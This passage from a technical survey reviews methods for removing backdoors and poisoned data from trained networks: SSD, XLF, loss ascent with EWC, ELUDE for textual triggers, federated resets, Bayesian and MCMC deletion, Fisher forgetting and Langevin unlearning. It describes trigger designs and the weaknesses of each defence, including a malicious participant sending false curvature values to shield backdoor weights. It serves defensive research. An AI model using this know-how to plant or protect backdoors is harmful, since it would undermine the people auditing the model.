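In a backdoor repair, the training set also contains poisoned examples that nobody has found. Let π be the share of poisoned examples in the reference data, and suppose that all poisoned examples give a weight the same score, F_poison. Then

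F_ref = (1 − π) F_clean + π F_poison.

For a weight that responds only to the trigger, F_clean is zero, so the ratio F_forget / F_ref is 1/π. Undetected poison therefore limits how suspicious a weight can look:

| Poison in the reference data | Largest ratio | Factor with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | no limit | 0 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1 |

At the low poison rates in the first three rows, the limit does little harm. At 10 per cent, the rate in many of the image tests described earlier, a threshold of α = 10 would select nothing. The defender would need a lower threshold, which would also select more clean weights.

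Using a small clean set would remove this limit but make F_ref less reliable. Weights that respond to features missing from the clean set have reference scores near zero, so even a tiny score on the forget set could make them look like part of the backdoor. The backdoor tests of SSD described below all used the contaminated training set, so they don't show how well SSD would work for a defender with only a small clean set.

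### Tests with only part of the poison identified

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) considered a developer who discovers after training that some of the data were manipulated. The developer still has the training set and has identified a random 10 to 100 per cent of the manipulated examples. The task is to correct the network's behaviour on all affected inputs, including those that resemble manipulated examples the developer never found.

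The main backdoor test used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. The attacker added a few white pixels to 500 training images, or 1 per cent of the set, and relabelled them as class zero. Goel and colleagues measured how many triggered test images the repaired network classified correctly, which is a stricter test than attack success rate (ASR).

They compared SSD with retraining from scratch after deleting the identified examples. In privacy work, retraining is ideal because the developer knows exactly which data to delete. Here, retraining made no difference until the developer had identified at least 80 per cent of the poison. With 80 per cent identified, 100 poisoned images remain, which is only 0.2 per cent of the training set but enough to plant the backdoor again. Fine-tuning on the remaining data failed for the same reason.

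SSD restored the correct labels with only 50 of the poisoned images identified, or 10 per cent. It doesn't train on the remaining data, so it can't learn the backdoor again. Because all the poisoned images contain the same trigger, 50 are enough to reveal the weights that respond to it.

However, SSD also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. Averaged over the different shares of identified poison, accuracy fell by 8.94 points on CIFAR-10, from 90.52 per cent, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100, from 73.79 per cent. Retraining and fine-tuning slightly improved accuracy on both. Goel and colleagues chose the best of 50 combinations of settings for each SSD result, and found that SSD's success depended heavily on this choice.

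### Why SSD failed on confused classes

The same study also tested a manipulation without a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attacker swapped the labels of half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures so that the network confused the two classes. SSD didn't improve accuracy on cats and dogs at any setting, even with all the swapped labels identified.

Goel and colleagues suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights, while confusion between classes is spread over many. They checked this by plotting SSD's importance ratio for every weight. The backdoored network had a few outliers with ratios of around 800, whereas no ratio in the network with class confusion reached 200. A ratio of 800 is well over the limit of 100 calculated earlier for a poison rate of 1 per cent. Either little undetected poison was left in the reference data, or the gradients of individual poisoned images varied widely.

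The outliers support the explanation but don't prove it, because the two manipulations also differ in what the network has to learn. All the backdoor examples share a feature that clean images lack. A cat labelled "dog" has the same features as any other cat, so the same weights process mislabelled and correctly labelled cats, and shrinking those weights can't separate the wrong labels from the right ones.

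This comparison suggests that SSD would work best against small-patch triggers. The composite attack, the hardest CIFAR-10 backdoor for FIP to remove, should also be hard for SSD, because its trigger relies on weights that the network needs to classify clean images.

### Replacing the Fisher score

The accuracy losses probably come from weights that SSD shrinks by mistake. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) attributes these mistakes to reference scores that are wrongly close to zero, which can make a harmless weight's ratio very large. The paper's method, XLF, keeps SSD's rule for selecting and shrinking weights but replaces the Fisher score with a more stable measure.

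XLF builds on an earlier variant by the same team. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, measured how strongly each weight affects the size of the network's output, which requires no labels. If f(x) is the list of output values for input x and ‖f(x)‖ is its length, both variants use the score

Ωᵢ = average of |∂‖f(x)‖ʷ / ∂θᵢ|.

The loss-free version sets w = 2, and XLF sets w = 1. The difference follows from the chain rule:

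∂‖f‖²/∂θᵢ = 2‖f‖ · ∂‖f‖/∂θᵢ.

With w = 2, an example with an output of length 10 counts ten times as much as an equally sensitive example with an output of length 1. With w = 1, they count equally. Schoepf and colleagues showed in a simulation with random outputs that squaring produces more extreme scores.

Neither score is a Fisher score, since neither involves the probability of a label. This may be an advantage. The empirical Fisher vanishes when the network becomes confident, but the derivatives of f(x) don't if f(x) contains the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

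Schoepf and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 backdoor tests with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which the defender had identified between 10 and 100 per cent. They also introduced a new search for α, so the table shows SSD with both the old and the new search. "Poison healed" is the accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy of a network retrained without any poison. It is above zero before the repair, partly because some triggered images belong to the attacker's class.

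| Method | Poison healed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24 | 0 |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68 | +0.04 |
| SSD, original search | 83.41 | −5.68 |
| SSD, new search | 87.52 | −3.76 |
| Loss-free SSD, new search | 92.49 | −2.62 |
| XLF, new search | 93.72 | −1.41 |

XLF reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points while removing more of the poison. The new search accounts for 1.92 points of this improvement and the new score for the other 2.35. With the same search, replacing the Fisher score with the loss-free score removed another 5 percentage points of the poison, and also dropping the square, as XLF does, removed a further 1.2.

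Given a single poisoned image, XLF healed 68.01 per cent of the poison on average, although results varied widely, while SSD changed nothing. If the defender has identified all the poison, retraining is better, healing 99.99 per cent compared with 94.50 per cent for XLF.

Further tests used a Vision Transformer, another type of image network, on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. XLF healed 97.28 per cent of the poison for a fixed patch and 97.67 per cent for a patch that appeared in a random corner. It healed only 80.78 per cent for faint sinusoidal stripes across the whole picture, and SSD healed 28.75 per cent. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that stripes are more closely entangled with the image than a patch is, which fits the view that SSD-type methods depend on the backdoor having its own weights.

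The same test was harder still on the full ImageNet. XLF healed 70.83 per cent of the poison for the fixed patch and 68.00 per cent for the stripes. SSD healed more of the stripe attack, 75.74 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 6.20 points, compared with 0.71 for XLF. No method could remove the moving patch on either dataset when starting from one poisoned image, presumably because one image shows only one of the patch's positions.

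### Raising the loss on poisoned examples

Instead of shrinking weights directly, a defender can train the network to stop predicting the attacker's label. Let B(θ) again be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's target as the correct answer. Gradient ascent raises this loss, which weakens the backdoor. An EWC penalty can protect normal behaviour at the same time, so the defender minimises

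−B(θ) + (λ/2) ∑ᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²,

where the Fisher scores Fᵢ come from clean data and λ is now the strength of the penalty. This is close to the ideal repair from the beginning, which minimised the clean loss minus the backdoor loss, except that the penalty replaces the clean loss.

Without the penalty, loss ascent has no natural stopping point. In the earlier example with two labels and one parameter, the gradient for the attacker's label is 1 minus that label's probability. It is only 0.001 while the backdoor is intact and the probability is 0.999, but it rises to 0.5 when the probability falls to 0.5, and to 0.99 when the probability falls to 0.01. The repair therefore starts slowly and changes the parameter fastest after the backdoor is gone.

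The ascent stops when the penalty's pull equals the gradient. The gradient in this example is never greater than 1, so a parameter can move by at most 1/(λF). With λ = 10, the limit is 0.025 for a parameter with F = 4 and 10 for one with F = 0.01. A parameter with F = 0 has no limit, which the defender can handle by capping B or by stopping when the network no longer predicts the attacker's label.

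*Defense Against Textual Backdoors via Elastic Weighted Consolidation-Based Machine Unlearning* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ELUDE, a method for repairing text classifiers. ELUDE first looks for the trigger using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. A rare string such as "cf" makes an ordinary sentence much less likely, so the string stands out. ELUDE then unlearns the trigger's effect, using EWC to keep the model from forgetting its original task.

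In tests on film reviews, offensive posts and news stories, ELUDE lowered the success rate of three attacks by an average of 60 per cent, while performance on the original task stayed similar. If the success rates began near 100 per cent, roughly 40 per cent of triggered inputs would still produce the attacker's label. An ordinary sentence used as a trigger, such as "I watch this movie", should be harder to find by perplexity.

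*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) applies the same approach to images. Its method, BAERASER, reconstructs likely trigger patterns from the backdoored network, then unlearns them by gradient ascent, with a penalty to limit damage to the rest of the network. The defender doesn't need any of the attacker's examples, but the accuracy of the reconstructed trigger limits how well the repair works.

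Another weakness of loss ascent is that it pushes the network away from the attacker's label without showing it the correct one. Goel and colleagues tested SCRUB, which alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and training on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB removed the backdoor only when the developer had identified most of the poison. It did much better on PCam, a set of tissue scans with only two labels, where moving away from the wrong label means moving towards the right one.

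Undetected poison also interferes with SCRUB, because SCRUB trains on the remaining data and so reinforces the backdoor. But this was also true on PCam, so not knowing the correct label was probably part of the problem on CIFAR-10. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can avoid both problems by pasting it onto clean images and training the network on their correct labels.

### When one participant supplied the poison

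In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each trains on its own data and sends the results to a central server, which combines them. If one participant turns out to be malicious, the defender can treat all of its data as the forget set without identifying individual poisoned examples.

*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (Balordi, Stella and colleagues, 2025) derives a score for this case from how much can be inferred from the trained weights about whether the target data were used. It defines a number t for how heavily the target data count in training, from 0 (left out) to 1 (fully included), and calculates the Fisher information about t. SSD and EWC instead use Fisher information about the network's parameters.

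Let hᵢ(t) be the curvature of the combined loss for parameter i. Balordi and colleagues assume that the trained value of each parameter follows a normal distribution with a precision proportional to hᵢ(t). If the centre of the distribution doesn't depend on t, each parameter contributes ½(hᵢ′/hᵢ)² to the Fisher information, where hᵢ′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with t. Dropping constants that are the same for all parameters gives the score

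(Hᵢ(target data) / Hᵢ(all data))².

This is the square of SSD's ratio, with the Hessian in place of the empirical Fisher. The two methods therefore rank parameters by much the same criterion, although their derivations differ.

Adding data to the training set can shift the centre of the weight distribution, but the derivation keeps the centre fixed and considers only the change in width. The omitted shift may be the larger effect, because if the distribution is narrow, as the derivation assumes, even a small shift would give more information about t than a change in width.

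The repair works as follows:

1. Each participant computes the diagonal of the Hessian on the data to be forgotten and on the rest of its data, and sends both to the server.
2. The server combines these values and calculates the score of every parameter.
3. Within each layer, the server ranks the parameters by score and resets the highest ones until they account for a chosen share of the layer's total.

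The reset parameters return to their values from before training. These values are usually random, so unlike the pre-trained BERT weights, they do not restore any useful earlier behaviour.

The backdoor test had five participants and used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One participant added a white 3 × 3 square to its images and labelled them all "9". The table gives averages and standard deviations over 20 runs.

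| Network | ASR (%) | Triggered images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 99.99 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| After the reset | 10.14 ± 10.35 | 57.41 ± 21.33 |
| Retrained without the malicious participant | 0.11 ± 0.08 | 99.14 ± 0.16 |

The reset removed most of the backdoor's effect, but the network assigned about a third of the triggered digits to a wrong class other than 9. This is a poor result for MNIST, where the retrained network makes almost no mistakes. The trigger may still have been interfering, or the reset may have damaged the network's overall ability to read digits. Accuracy on ordinary digits would help distinguish these explanations, but the backdoor results don't include it.

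They also don't include a comparison with resetting the same number of parameters at random. In privacy tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, resetting the parameters chosen by the score worked better than random resets when participants had different kinds of data, but not when their data were similar. In a further experiment, most of the advantage disappeared after one round of retraining.

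The method also needs every participant to cooperate, including the one that planted the backdoor. Only that participant can compute the curvature on its own data, and it could send false values to protect the backdoor's weights.

### Finding the poisoned examples

In most other cases, the defender must find poisoned examples before using any of these repairs. The first sign of a backdoor is often a strange prediction, such as when the deployed network classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces one such prediction back to the training examples that caused it.

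They start with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. If g_train and g_test are the gradients of the loss on a training example and on the affected test input, the influence is

−g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train,

where H is the Hessian of the training loss. On its own, this score found too few poisoned examples or flagged too many clean ones. Li and colleagues therefore look at how it changes when they alter the test input. They give the input a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it, which breaks its connection with the poisoned examples. The influence of those examples then falls sharply, while that of clean examples shows no consistent pattern. The method flags a training example if its influence drops by more than a set amount for nearly all the alterations.

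In a test on CIFAR-10 with 500 BadNets images, this method found 99.1 per cent of the poison. But only 17.6 per cent of the flagged examples were poisoned, so it flagged about 2,800 images to find 496. Retraining without the flagged images still worked well, because they included almost all the poison and only a small part of the clean data. Across three attacks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, retraining always brought ASR below 5 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

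SSD also removed the backdoors when Li and colleagues used the flagged images as its forget set, but accuracy fell considerably. Clean images in the forget set dilute the difference that SSD relies on. At a poison rate of 1 per cent, a weight that responds only to the trigger has a ratio of about 100 if every image in the forget set is poisoned, but about 17.6 if only 17.6 per cent are. The defender then has to lower α, which makes SSD shrink more of the weights that the network needs to classify clean images.

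The choice of repair therefore depends on how the defender found the poison. SSD and XLF can work from a small sample, so they suit a defender who has a few examples that are certainly poisoned. If the defender has a long list that contains almost all the poison but also many clean images, retraining or fine-tuning on the remaining data is a better choice, as long as the training set is still available.

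## Removing poisoned data from a Bayesian posterior

SSD and loss ascent both need tuning because neither has a rule for how far to move each weight. Bayes' rule provides one in principle. Training combines clean and poisoned data into a posterior, and a defender who knows the poisoned data can reverse the calculation to remove their influence.

Most work on removing data from a Bayesian posterior concerns privacy, where a user asks a company to delete their data. Rawat and colleagues suggest removing backdoored data as another possible use, but published tests of these methods cover only deleted users, random images and wrong labels, not backdoor triggers.

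### The exact rule

Let D be the full training data, E the examples to delete and R the examples that remain. The posterior without the deleted data is

p(θ|R) ∝ p(θ|D) / p(E|θ).

The full posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood of every training example. Dividing by the likelihood of the poisoned examples E leaves the posterior that retraining on the remaining examples R would give.

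Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020) point out in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning* that the rule assumes E and R are independent once θ is known, so that p(D|θ) = p(R|θ) p(E|θ). Ordinary classification meets this condition. Batch normalisation breaks it slightly, because during training each image's output depends on the other images in its batch. The rule also requires the whole posterior, while a defender normally has only one set of trained weights.

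The defender must calculate p(E|θ), which requires either the poisoned examples or a model of them. The defender could reconstruct the trigger, paste it onto clean images and give them the attacker's label. But the likelihood also depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker used, which the defender would have to guess.

Even an exact Bayesian calculation only matches retraining without the identified examples. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, retraining failed unless the developer had identified most of the poisoned data. Exact Bayesian removal would fail in the same cases, including those where SSD succeeded, because it removes only the evidence from the identified examples. SSD can also reduce the effect of unidentified examples because it changes weights that both groups share.

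### The rule with one parameter

If the posterior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, division becomes subtraction. The precisions subtract, and so do the products of precision and mean. Suppose that the full posterior has precision 10 and mean 1, and the deleted data contribute precision 4 and mean 2.5. The result has

precision = 10 − 4 = 6,

mean = (10 × 1 − 4 × 2.5)/6 = 0.

If the defender had identified only half of the poison, with precision 2 and the same mean, removing it would have left a posterior with precision 8 and mean 0.625.

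Overestimating the precision of the deleted data causes a different problem:

| Estimated precision of the deleted data | Resulting precision | Resulting mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 2 | −5 |
| 11 | −1 | none |

An estimate of 8 could come from assuming twice as many poisoned examples as the attacker used. It still produces a valid distribution, but the new mean overshoots the right answer by five times the original mean's error. With an estimate of 11, the result is proportional to exp(½(θ − 17.5)²). This grows without limit in both directions, so it cannot be a probability distribution, and the method fails.

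### Laplace approximation

For a neural network, nobody can write down the exact posterior, so every practical method starts from an approximation. Rawat and colleagues tested two of them. The first, L-BUN, starts from the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian q(θ) centred on the trained weights. It then finds the weights that maximise

log q(θ) − log p(E|θ).

The first term keeps the weights near their trained values, and the second raises the loss on the deleted examples. This closely resembles loss ascent with an EWC penalty, so that method has a Bayesian justification when the data to delete are known. However, q comes from the full data, including the poison, whereas the EWC penalties described earlier take their Fisher scores from clean data.

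After finding the new weights, L-BUN subtracts the curvature of the deleted data from the old precision. It measures the old precision at the trained weights but the deleted data's curvature at the new weights, so the difference can be negative even if both measurements are accurate.

Rawat and colleagues also give an example in which the curvatures are all correct and taken at the same point. Two observations each contribute a precision of 2, but the Laplace approximation to the full posterior has a precision of only 1 because the prior curves the other way near its centre. Removing one observation leaves a precision of 1 − 2 = −1. The exact posterior is still well behaved because the prior falls off steeply further out, which the Gaussian approximation doesn't capture.

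Suppose that the single parameter θ of the earlier two-label classifier responds only to the backdoor trigger and has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and precision 1. The attacker adds 500 poisoned examples, all with the same label. Training settles at θ = 4.67, where the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.991. The Laplace approximation there has a precision of 5.62. Deleting all the poisoned examples should restore the prior, with θ centred on 0 and a probability of 0.5 for that label.

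L-BUN's objective instead has its maximum at about θ = −84, because the Gaussian is far too weak to offset the rising loss on 500 examples. Multiplying log q by an adjustable strength doesn't solve the problem, because no strength puts a maximum at 0. Depending on the strength, the repaired classifier gives the attacker's label a probability either above 0.97, so the backdoor survives, or below 0.16, so the trigger now strongly pushes the prediction away from that label.

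A single Newton step from the trained weights does much better here. It uses the slope and curvature of the deleted data at θ = 4.67, where their precision is 4.62. The result has mean 0 and precision 5.62 − 4.62 = 1, which is exactly right because only the Gaussian prior remains after the deletion. But the step depends on a small difference between two larger precisions. Overestimating the deleted precision by 10 per cent moves the mean to −4, and overestimating it by 22 per cent makes the result's precision negative.

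### Variational inference

Variational inference chooses a manageable family of distributions, such as Gaussians with independent parameters, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To delete data, Nguyen and colleagues search for the distribution q that minimises

E_q[log p(E|θ)] + KL(q ‖ p(θ|D)).

The first term makes the deleted examples less likely, and the second keeps q near the full posterior. This sum provably differs from the KL divergence between q and the retrained posterior only by a constant. Minimising it therefore gives the same result as variational retraining on the remaining data, but doesn't require access to the remaining data. *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) derives the same objective from a principle of information conservation and extends it to losses that are not likelihoods.

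The proof assumes that p(θ|D) is exact. In practice, the defender has only the approximation from the original training, which is least accurate for weights to which it assigns low probability. Variational inference usually makes the distribution too narrow, and training rarely draws samples from its tails. p(E|θ) may also be tiny there, so dividing by it magnifies the error.

Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies. The first leaves the posterior unchanged wherever its density is below a chosen fraction of its peak. The second minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the target distribution to q. It uses samples from the original approximation, so it seldom relies on weights in the tails.

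The second remedy was more reliable. In a test on a simple two-class problem, the first objective without a density threshold made the model assign the region of the deleted points to the wrong class. The reversed version worked well without a threshold. On a dataset of about two million flights, deleting 100,000 of them gave these distances from the retrained posterior:

| Method, without a density threshold | KL divergence from retraining |
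|---|---|
| No deletion | 4,344 |
| Original objective | 2,630 |
| Reversed KL divergence | 455 |

These results are for a sparse Gaussian process, a statistical model with 50 main variables in this test. The test closest to a deep network used Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. Nguyen and colleagues deleted 10,000 random pictures, but treated only the 650 weights feeding the output layer as uncertain and fixed all the others. The reversed version then made the same prediction as the retrained model on 99.34 per cent of test images, and as the original model on 99.22 per cent. The difference is only 12 images in 10,000, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the deletion worked.

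Poisoned examples should be much harder to delete than random images. Most of what the network learns from a random image it can also learn from the remaining ones, so deleting that image barely changes the posterior. But nothing in the clean data supports a backdoor, so removing the poison should move the trigger's weights far, perhaps into the tails of the old posterior. Both remedies restrict unlearning in the tails, and Nguyen and colleagues identify this restriction as a main influence on how well their methods work.

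### Deleting informative data from a small network

Rawat and colleagues tested deletion on data that matter. They trained a network with 50 hidden units to fit 300 noisy points on a sine wave, then deleted the 200 points in the middle. A network retrained on the two remaining clusters should make much less certain predictions in the gap between them.

With L-BUN, the predictions shifted slightly and became more uncertain in the gap, as they should. The variational method, V-BUN, uses the objective of Nguyen and colleagues with their density threshold. It shifted the predictions further, and in one case they no longer passed through a cluster that the network was supposed to remember. V-BUN was also overconfident from the start.

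Both methods were very sensitive to their settings. With weak constraints, they made the deleted data extremely unlikely instead of forgetting it. A network never trained on the middle points would be uncertain there and would still give the true values some probability. A flexible model can even give the deleted data a likelihood of zero, in which case the updated posterior does not exist.

Dividing the posterior by the likelihood of data that the network never trained on causes similar problems. Rawat and colleagues showed this with a linear model, where "deleting" an unseen point produced a meaningless posterior and deleting points further from the truth left no valid distribution. A defender working with a reconstructed trigger faces a serious risk of this, because none of the reconstructed examples were in the training set.

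They suggest making predictions on the deleted data as uncertain as possible instead of as wrong as possible. That would prevent the overshoot in the classifier example, where the correct probability is 0.5. But a clean network would confidently predict the true class of a real image with a trigger, so maximum uncertainty would be the wrong target for those images.

### Sampling weights and reweighting the samples

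Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) represents a posterior by a large collection of sampled weights instead of a formula. At each step, a simple version proposes a random change to the current weights. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior density, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old. After many steps, the samples approximate the posterior.

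Nguyen, Oikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning*, apply the division rule to such a collection:

1. During training, draw samples from the full posterior and store each one with its log-density.
2. When someone identifies data to delete, calculate p(E|θ) for every stored sample.
3. Give each sample a weight proportional to 1/p(E|θ).
4. Use the weighted average of the samples as the new parameters, or pick the sample with the highest density under the new posterior.

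The samples always stay valid, so the precision can't become negative. But reweighting can't add samples in regions that had none. In the Gaussian example, the full posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32, while the posterior after deletion is centred on 0. Fewer than one in a thousand stored samples would be below 0, so the weighted average would depend on a few extreme ones.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore sample from a flattened posterior, the original density raised to a power α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the precision in the example falls from 10 to 1, and about 159 samples in a thousand are below 0. Step 3 has to correct for the flattening as well as for the deleted data.

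Flattening can't compensate for a large number of parameters. If ten independent parameters all had to move as in the example, only about one flattened sample in 100 million would be below 0 for all ten. Networks have millions of parameters, and storing thousands of copies would also take a lot of memory. The tests use only logistic regression because Nguyen and colleagues wanted to study deletion where MCMC itself works well.

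One of these tests comes fairly close to data poisoning. It used a classifier of phishing pages trained on about 100,000 web pages, including a group of 200 similar pages with reversed labels. The test was repeated for 20 different groups. Deleting the mislabelled pages generally improved accuracy, both for classifiers with 5 features and for those with 52.

An influence-function method from the same line of work as *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* (2022) estimates how each deletion should change the samples. It did about as well as the reweighting method with five features and better with 52. Unlike the reweighting method, it needs access to the remaining training data.

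Nguyen and colleagues also suggest using quick deletion to find malicious data. A developer would remove each data supplier's contribution in turn and see whether test accuracy rises. This worked for the mislabelled pages, but it would probably miss a backdoor, which is designed to leave accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged.

### When the defender has only clean data

A defender who doesn't have the poisoned data can't divide its likelihood out of the posterior. They can only multiply the old posterior by the likelihood of the clean set, which is ordinary Bayesian updating. The old posterior summarises the whole training set, so it will dominate a small clean set.

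Suppose that one parameter has an old mean of 1 with precision 10, and that the clean set favours 0 with precision 2. The updated mean is

(10 × 1 + 2 × 0)/(10 + 2) = 0.83.

If the defender first reduced the old precision to 1, the updated mean would be 1/3 ≈ 0.33. This weakened prior is an illustration, not a published repair. The closest published method is the flattened posterior of Nguyen and colleagues, which makes the same change in precision when α = 0.1. However, they use flattening only to draw a wider range of samples, and they still need the deleted data to weight those samples.

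Weakening the old posterior wouldn't necessarily remove a backdoor either. If a weight responds only to the trigger, the clean set adds no precision to its estimate. However weak the old posterior becomes, the weight's updated mean stays at 1 and only its uncertainty grows. A defender who used the mean would therefore keep the backdoor, though drawing a random value from the updated distribution could disrupt it.

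Karim and colleagues' NGF and FIP also use only clean data, but they avoid part of this problem because the precision of their penalty comes from those data alone. Both methods adjust a single set of weights without sampling from a posterior or fitting one. Few, if any, tested backdoor repairs do either.

### Fisher forgetting

Adding noise to the weights is a simpler way to use the extra uncertainty. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) propose Fisher forgetting, which adds more noise to weights that the retained data constrain less. The noise is meant to keep anyone who inspects the network from telling whether it was trained on the deleted data.

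Consider one weight that is a distance d from the value it would have after retraining. Adding noise with standard deviation s hides this distance, leaving at most about ½d²/s² of information about the deleted data. The noise also raises the loss on retained data by about ½Fs², where F is the weight's Fisher score on those data. The best compromise minimises

½Fs² + ½λd²/s²,

where λ sets the importance of forgetting. Setting the derivative to zero gives s⁴ = λd²/F. Golatkar and colleagues don't know d for each weight, so they assume that it has the same typical size everywhere. The noise is then proportional to F^(−1/4).

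The fourth root keeps the differences in noise between weights fairly mild. If a weight with F = 4 receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight with F = 0.01 receives 0.22 and one with F = 0.0001 receives 0.71. Weights with F = 0 would receive unlimited noise, so an implementation must cap it.

A defender could apply this without any poisoned examples by computing F on the clean set. But the assumption about d suits small deletions better than backdoors. Golatkar and colleagues require that the deleted data be a small part of the total and that removing them would change the trained weights only slightly. Poison can be a small part of the data and still violate the second condition, because the weights involved in detecting the trigger may end up far from where clean training would put them.

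If the defender had an estimate of d for each weight, the formula would add the most noise where d²/F is largest. Fine-purifying uses this ratio to identify poisoned parameters, with the pre-trained weights in place of the retrained ones. The two methods would therefore rank the weights in the same order, although they start from different theories and Fine-purifying moves the weights back instead of adding noise.

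Golatkar and colleagues originally derived a more precise update, a Newton step towards the retrained weights followed by noise. They dropped the step because the diagonal Fisher was too inaccurate for it, but found it accurate enough to set the noise. This is consistent with the classifier example, where a modest error in the curvature ruined the Newton step.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on Lacuna-10, a set of faces of ten celebrities, by forgetting 100 images from one class. Each figure is an average over three runs.

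| Network | CIFAR-10: test error (%) | CIFAR-10: error on forgotten images (%) | Lacuna-10: test error (%) | Lacuna-10: error on forgotten images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Retrained without the images | 14.6 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned on the remaining data | 13.5 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 19.8 | 23.3 | 14.5 | 8.0 |

Fine-tuning caused no forgetting. On the images to be forgotten, Fisher forgetting came much closer to the results of retraining, but it raised the test error by four to five points. Networks also took longer to relearn those images after Fisher forgetting than after simpler methods such as loss ascent. Slow relearning would be valuable in a backdoor repair, since further tuning can revive some backdoors that seem to be gone.

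The method uses low Fisher scores to identify weights that can safely take a lot of noise, but the Breakout test by Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that such scores can mislead. Golatkar and colleagues offer a variant that does not rely on these local scores. It finds the most noise each weight can tolerate by adding noise during an optimisation and measuring the actual loss on the retained data. On CIFAR-10, this variant had a similar test error of 20.9 per cent but forgot less, with an error of 6.3 per cent on the images it was meant to forget.

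### Langevin unlearning

Fisher forgetting adds noise once, after training. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, add it at every step, both in the original training and in the repair. Each update is

θ ← Π(θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ησ²) · W),

where L is the average loss, η is the learning rate, σ sets the noise level and W is fresh Gaussian noise. Π brings the weights back to the edge of a fixed ball if they leave it.

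The weights keep moving, but Chien and colleagues prove that their distribution converges to the same limit from any starting point. With small steps, the limit's density is roughly proportional to exp(−L(θ)/σ²) inside the ball. For a suitable σ and a loss that includes the prior, this density is the Bayesian posterior. To delete data, the developer replaces the unwanted examples and continues the same noisy training. The distribution then moves from the old posterior to the new one without any division, so a negative precision can't occur.

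The guarantee is that the gap between this distribution and the one from retraining shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. It holds under these conditions:

- The developer used the same noisy procedure for the original training and ran it until the distribution had settled, or nearly so.
- The loss is smooth in the weights, which excludes networks with ReLU activations.
- The gradient for each example has a limited size, which the developer can ensure by clipping it.
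- The weights stay within the fixed ball.
- The repair trains on the full updated dataset.

Someone who downloads a suspect network can't satisfy the first or last condition. The method suits a developer who planned for deletions from the start and kept the data. That developer must also find nearly all the poisoned data, because training on the updated dataset would otherwise reinforce the backdoor.

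Deleting many examples is less of an obstacle. The bound on the initial gap grows with the square of the number of deleted examples, so it is 250,000 times larger for 500 examples than for one. Because the gap shrinks exponentially, the number of extra steps depends only on the natural logarithm of this factor, about 12.

For neural networks, the shrinking may be too slow to be practical. The worst-case rate for a non-convex loss involves a constant that grows exponentially with the square of the ball's radius divided by the noise variance per step. With a radius of 1 and a variance of 0.01, this constant includes a factor of at least e^400, a number with 174 digits. The guarantee still holds, but it could require more steps than any computer could run.

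Chien and colleagues acknowledge that their bound for non-convex losses is too loose to use, and they test only logistic regression, where the loss is convex. Deleting one example with a single step gave about the same accuracy as retraining for 10,000 steps. Deleting 100 examples at once took up to about 2,500 steps, depending on the noise level. One test used CIFAR-10 images, but the method trained only a final layer on features that a public network had already extracted from them.

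## Memory, computing time and model size

Most of the repair methods described so far keep one Fisher score per parameter and ignore how parameters interact. More detailed approximations of the Fisher information need memory and computing time that rise steeply with model size.

### What each approximation stores

For a network with N parameters, a diagonal Fisher matrix has N values to store and the full matrix has N². The table assumes four bytes per value. Its first column is for a network about the size of the PreActResNet18 networks in the CIFAR-10 tests, and its second is for a language model that is small by current standards.

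| Stored quantity | 11.2 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher | 45 MB | 28 GB |
| Diagonal Fisher and a copy of the old weights | 90 MB | 56 GB |
| 1,000 sampled sets of weights | 45 GB | 28 TB |
| Full Fisher matrix | 500 TB | 196 million TB |

The full matrix is symmetric, so half of it would be enough, but 250 TB is no more practical than 500.

Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam stores four values per parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For 7 billion parameters, that takes 112 GB. An EWC penalty also needs each parameter's old value, to compare with the current one, and its Fisher information. These two additions raise the total to 168 GB.

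A method can keep the full Fisher matrix by repairing only part of the network. NGF changes only the last layer, and Karim and colleagues describe its Fisher matrix as tractable for this reason. This is true for CIFAR-10, but the last layer, and so its matrix, grows with the number of classes. The storage figures below follow from the layer sizes they report.

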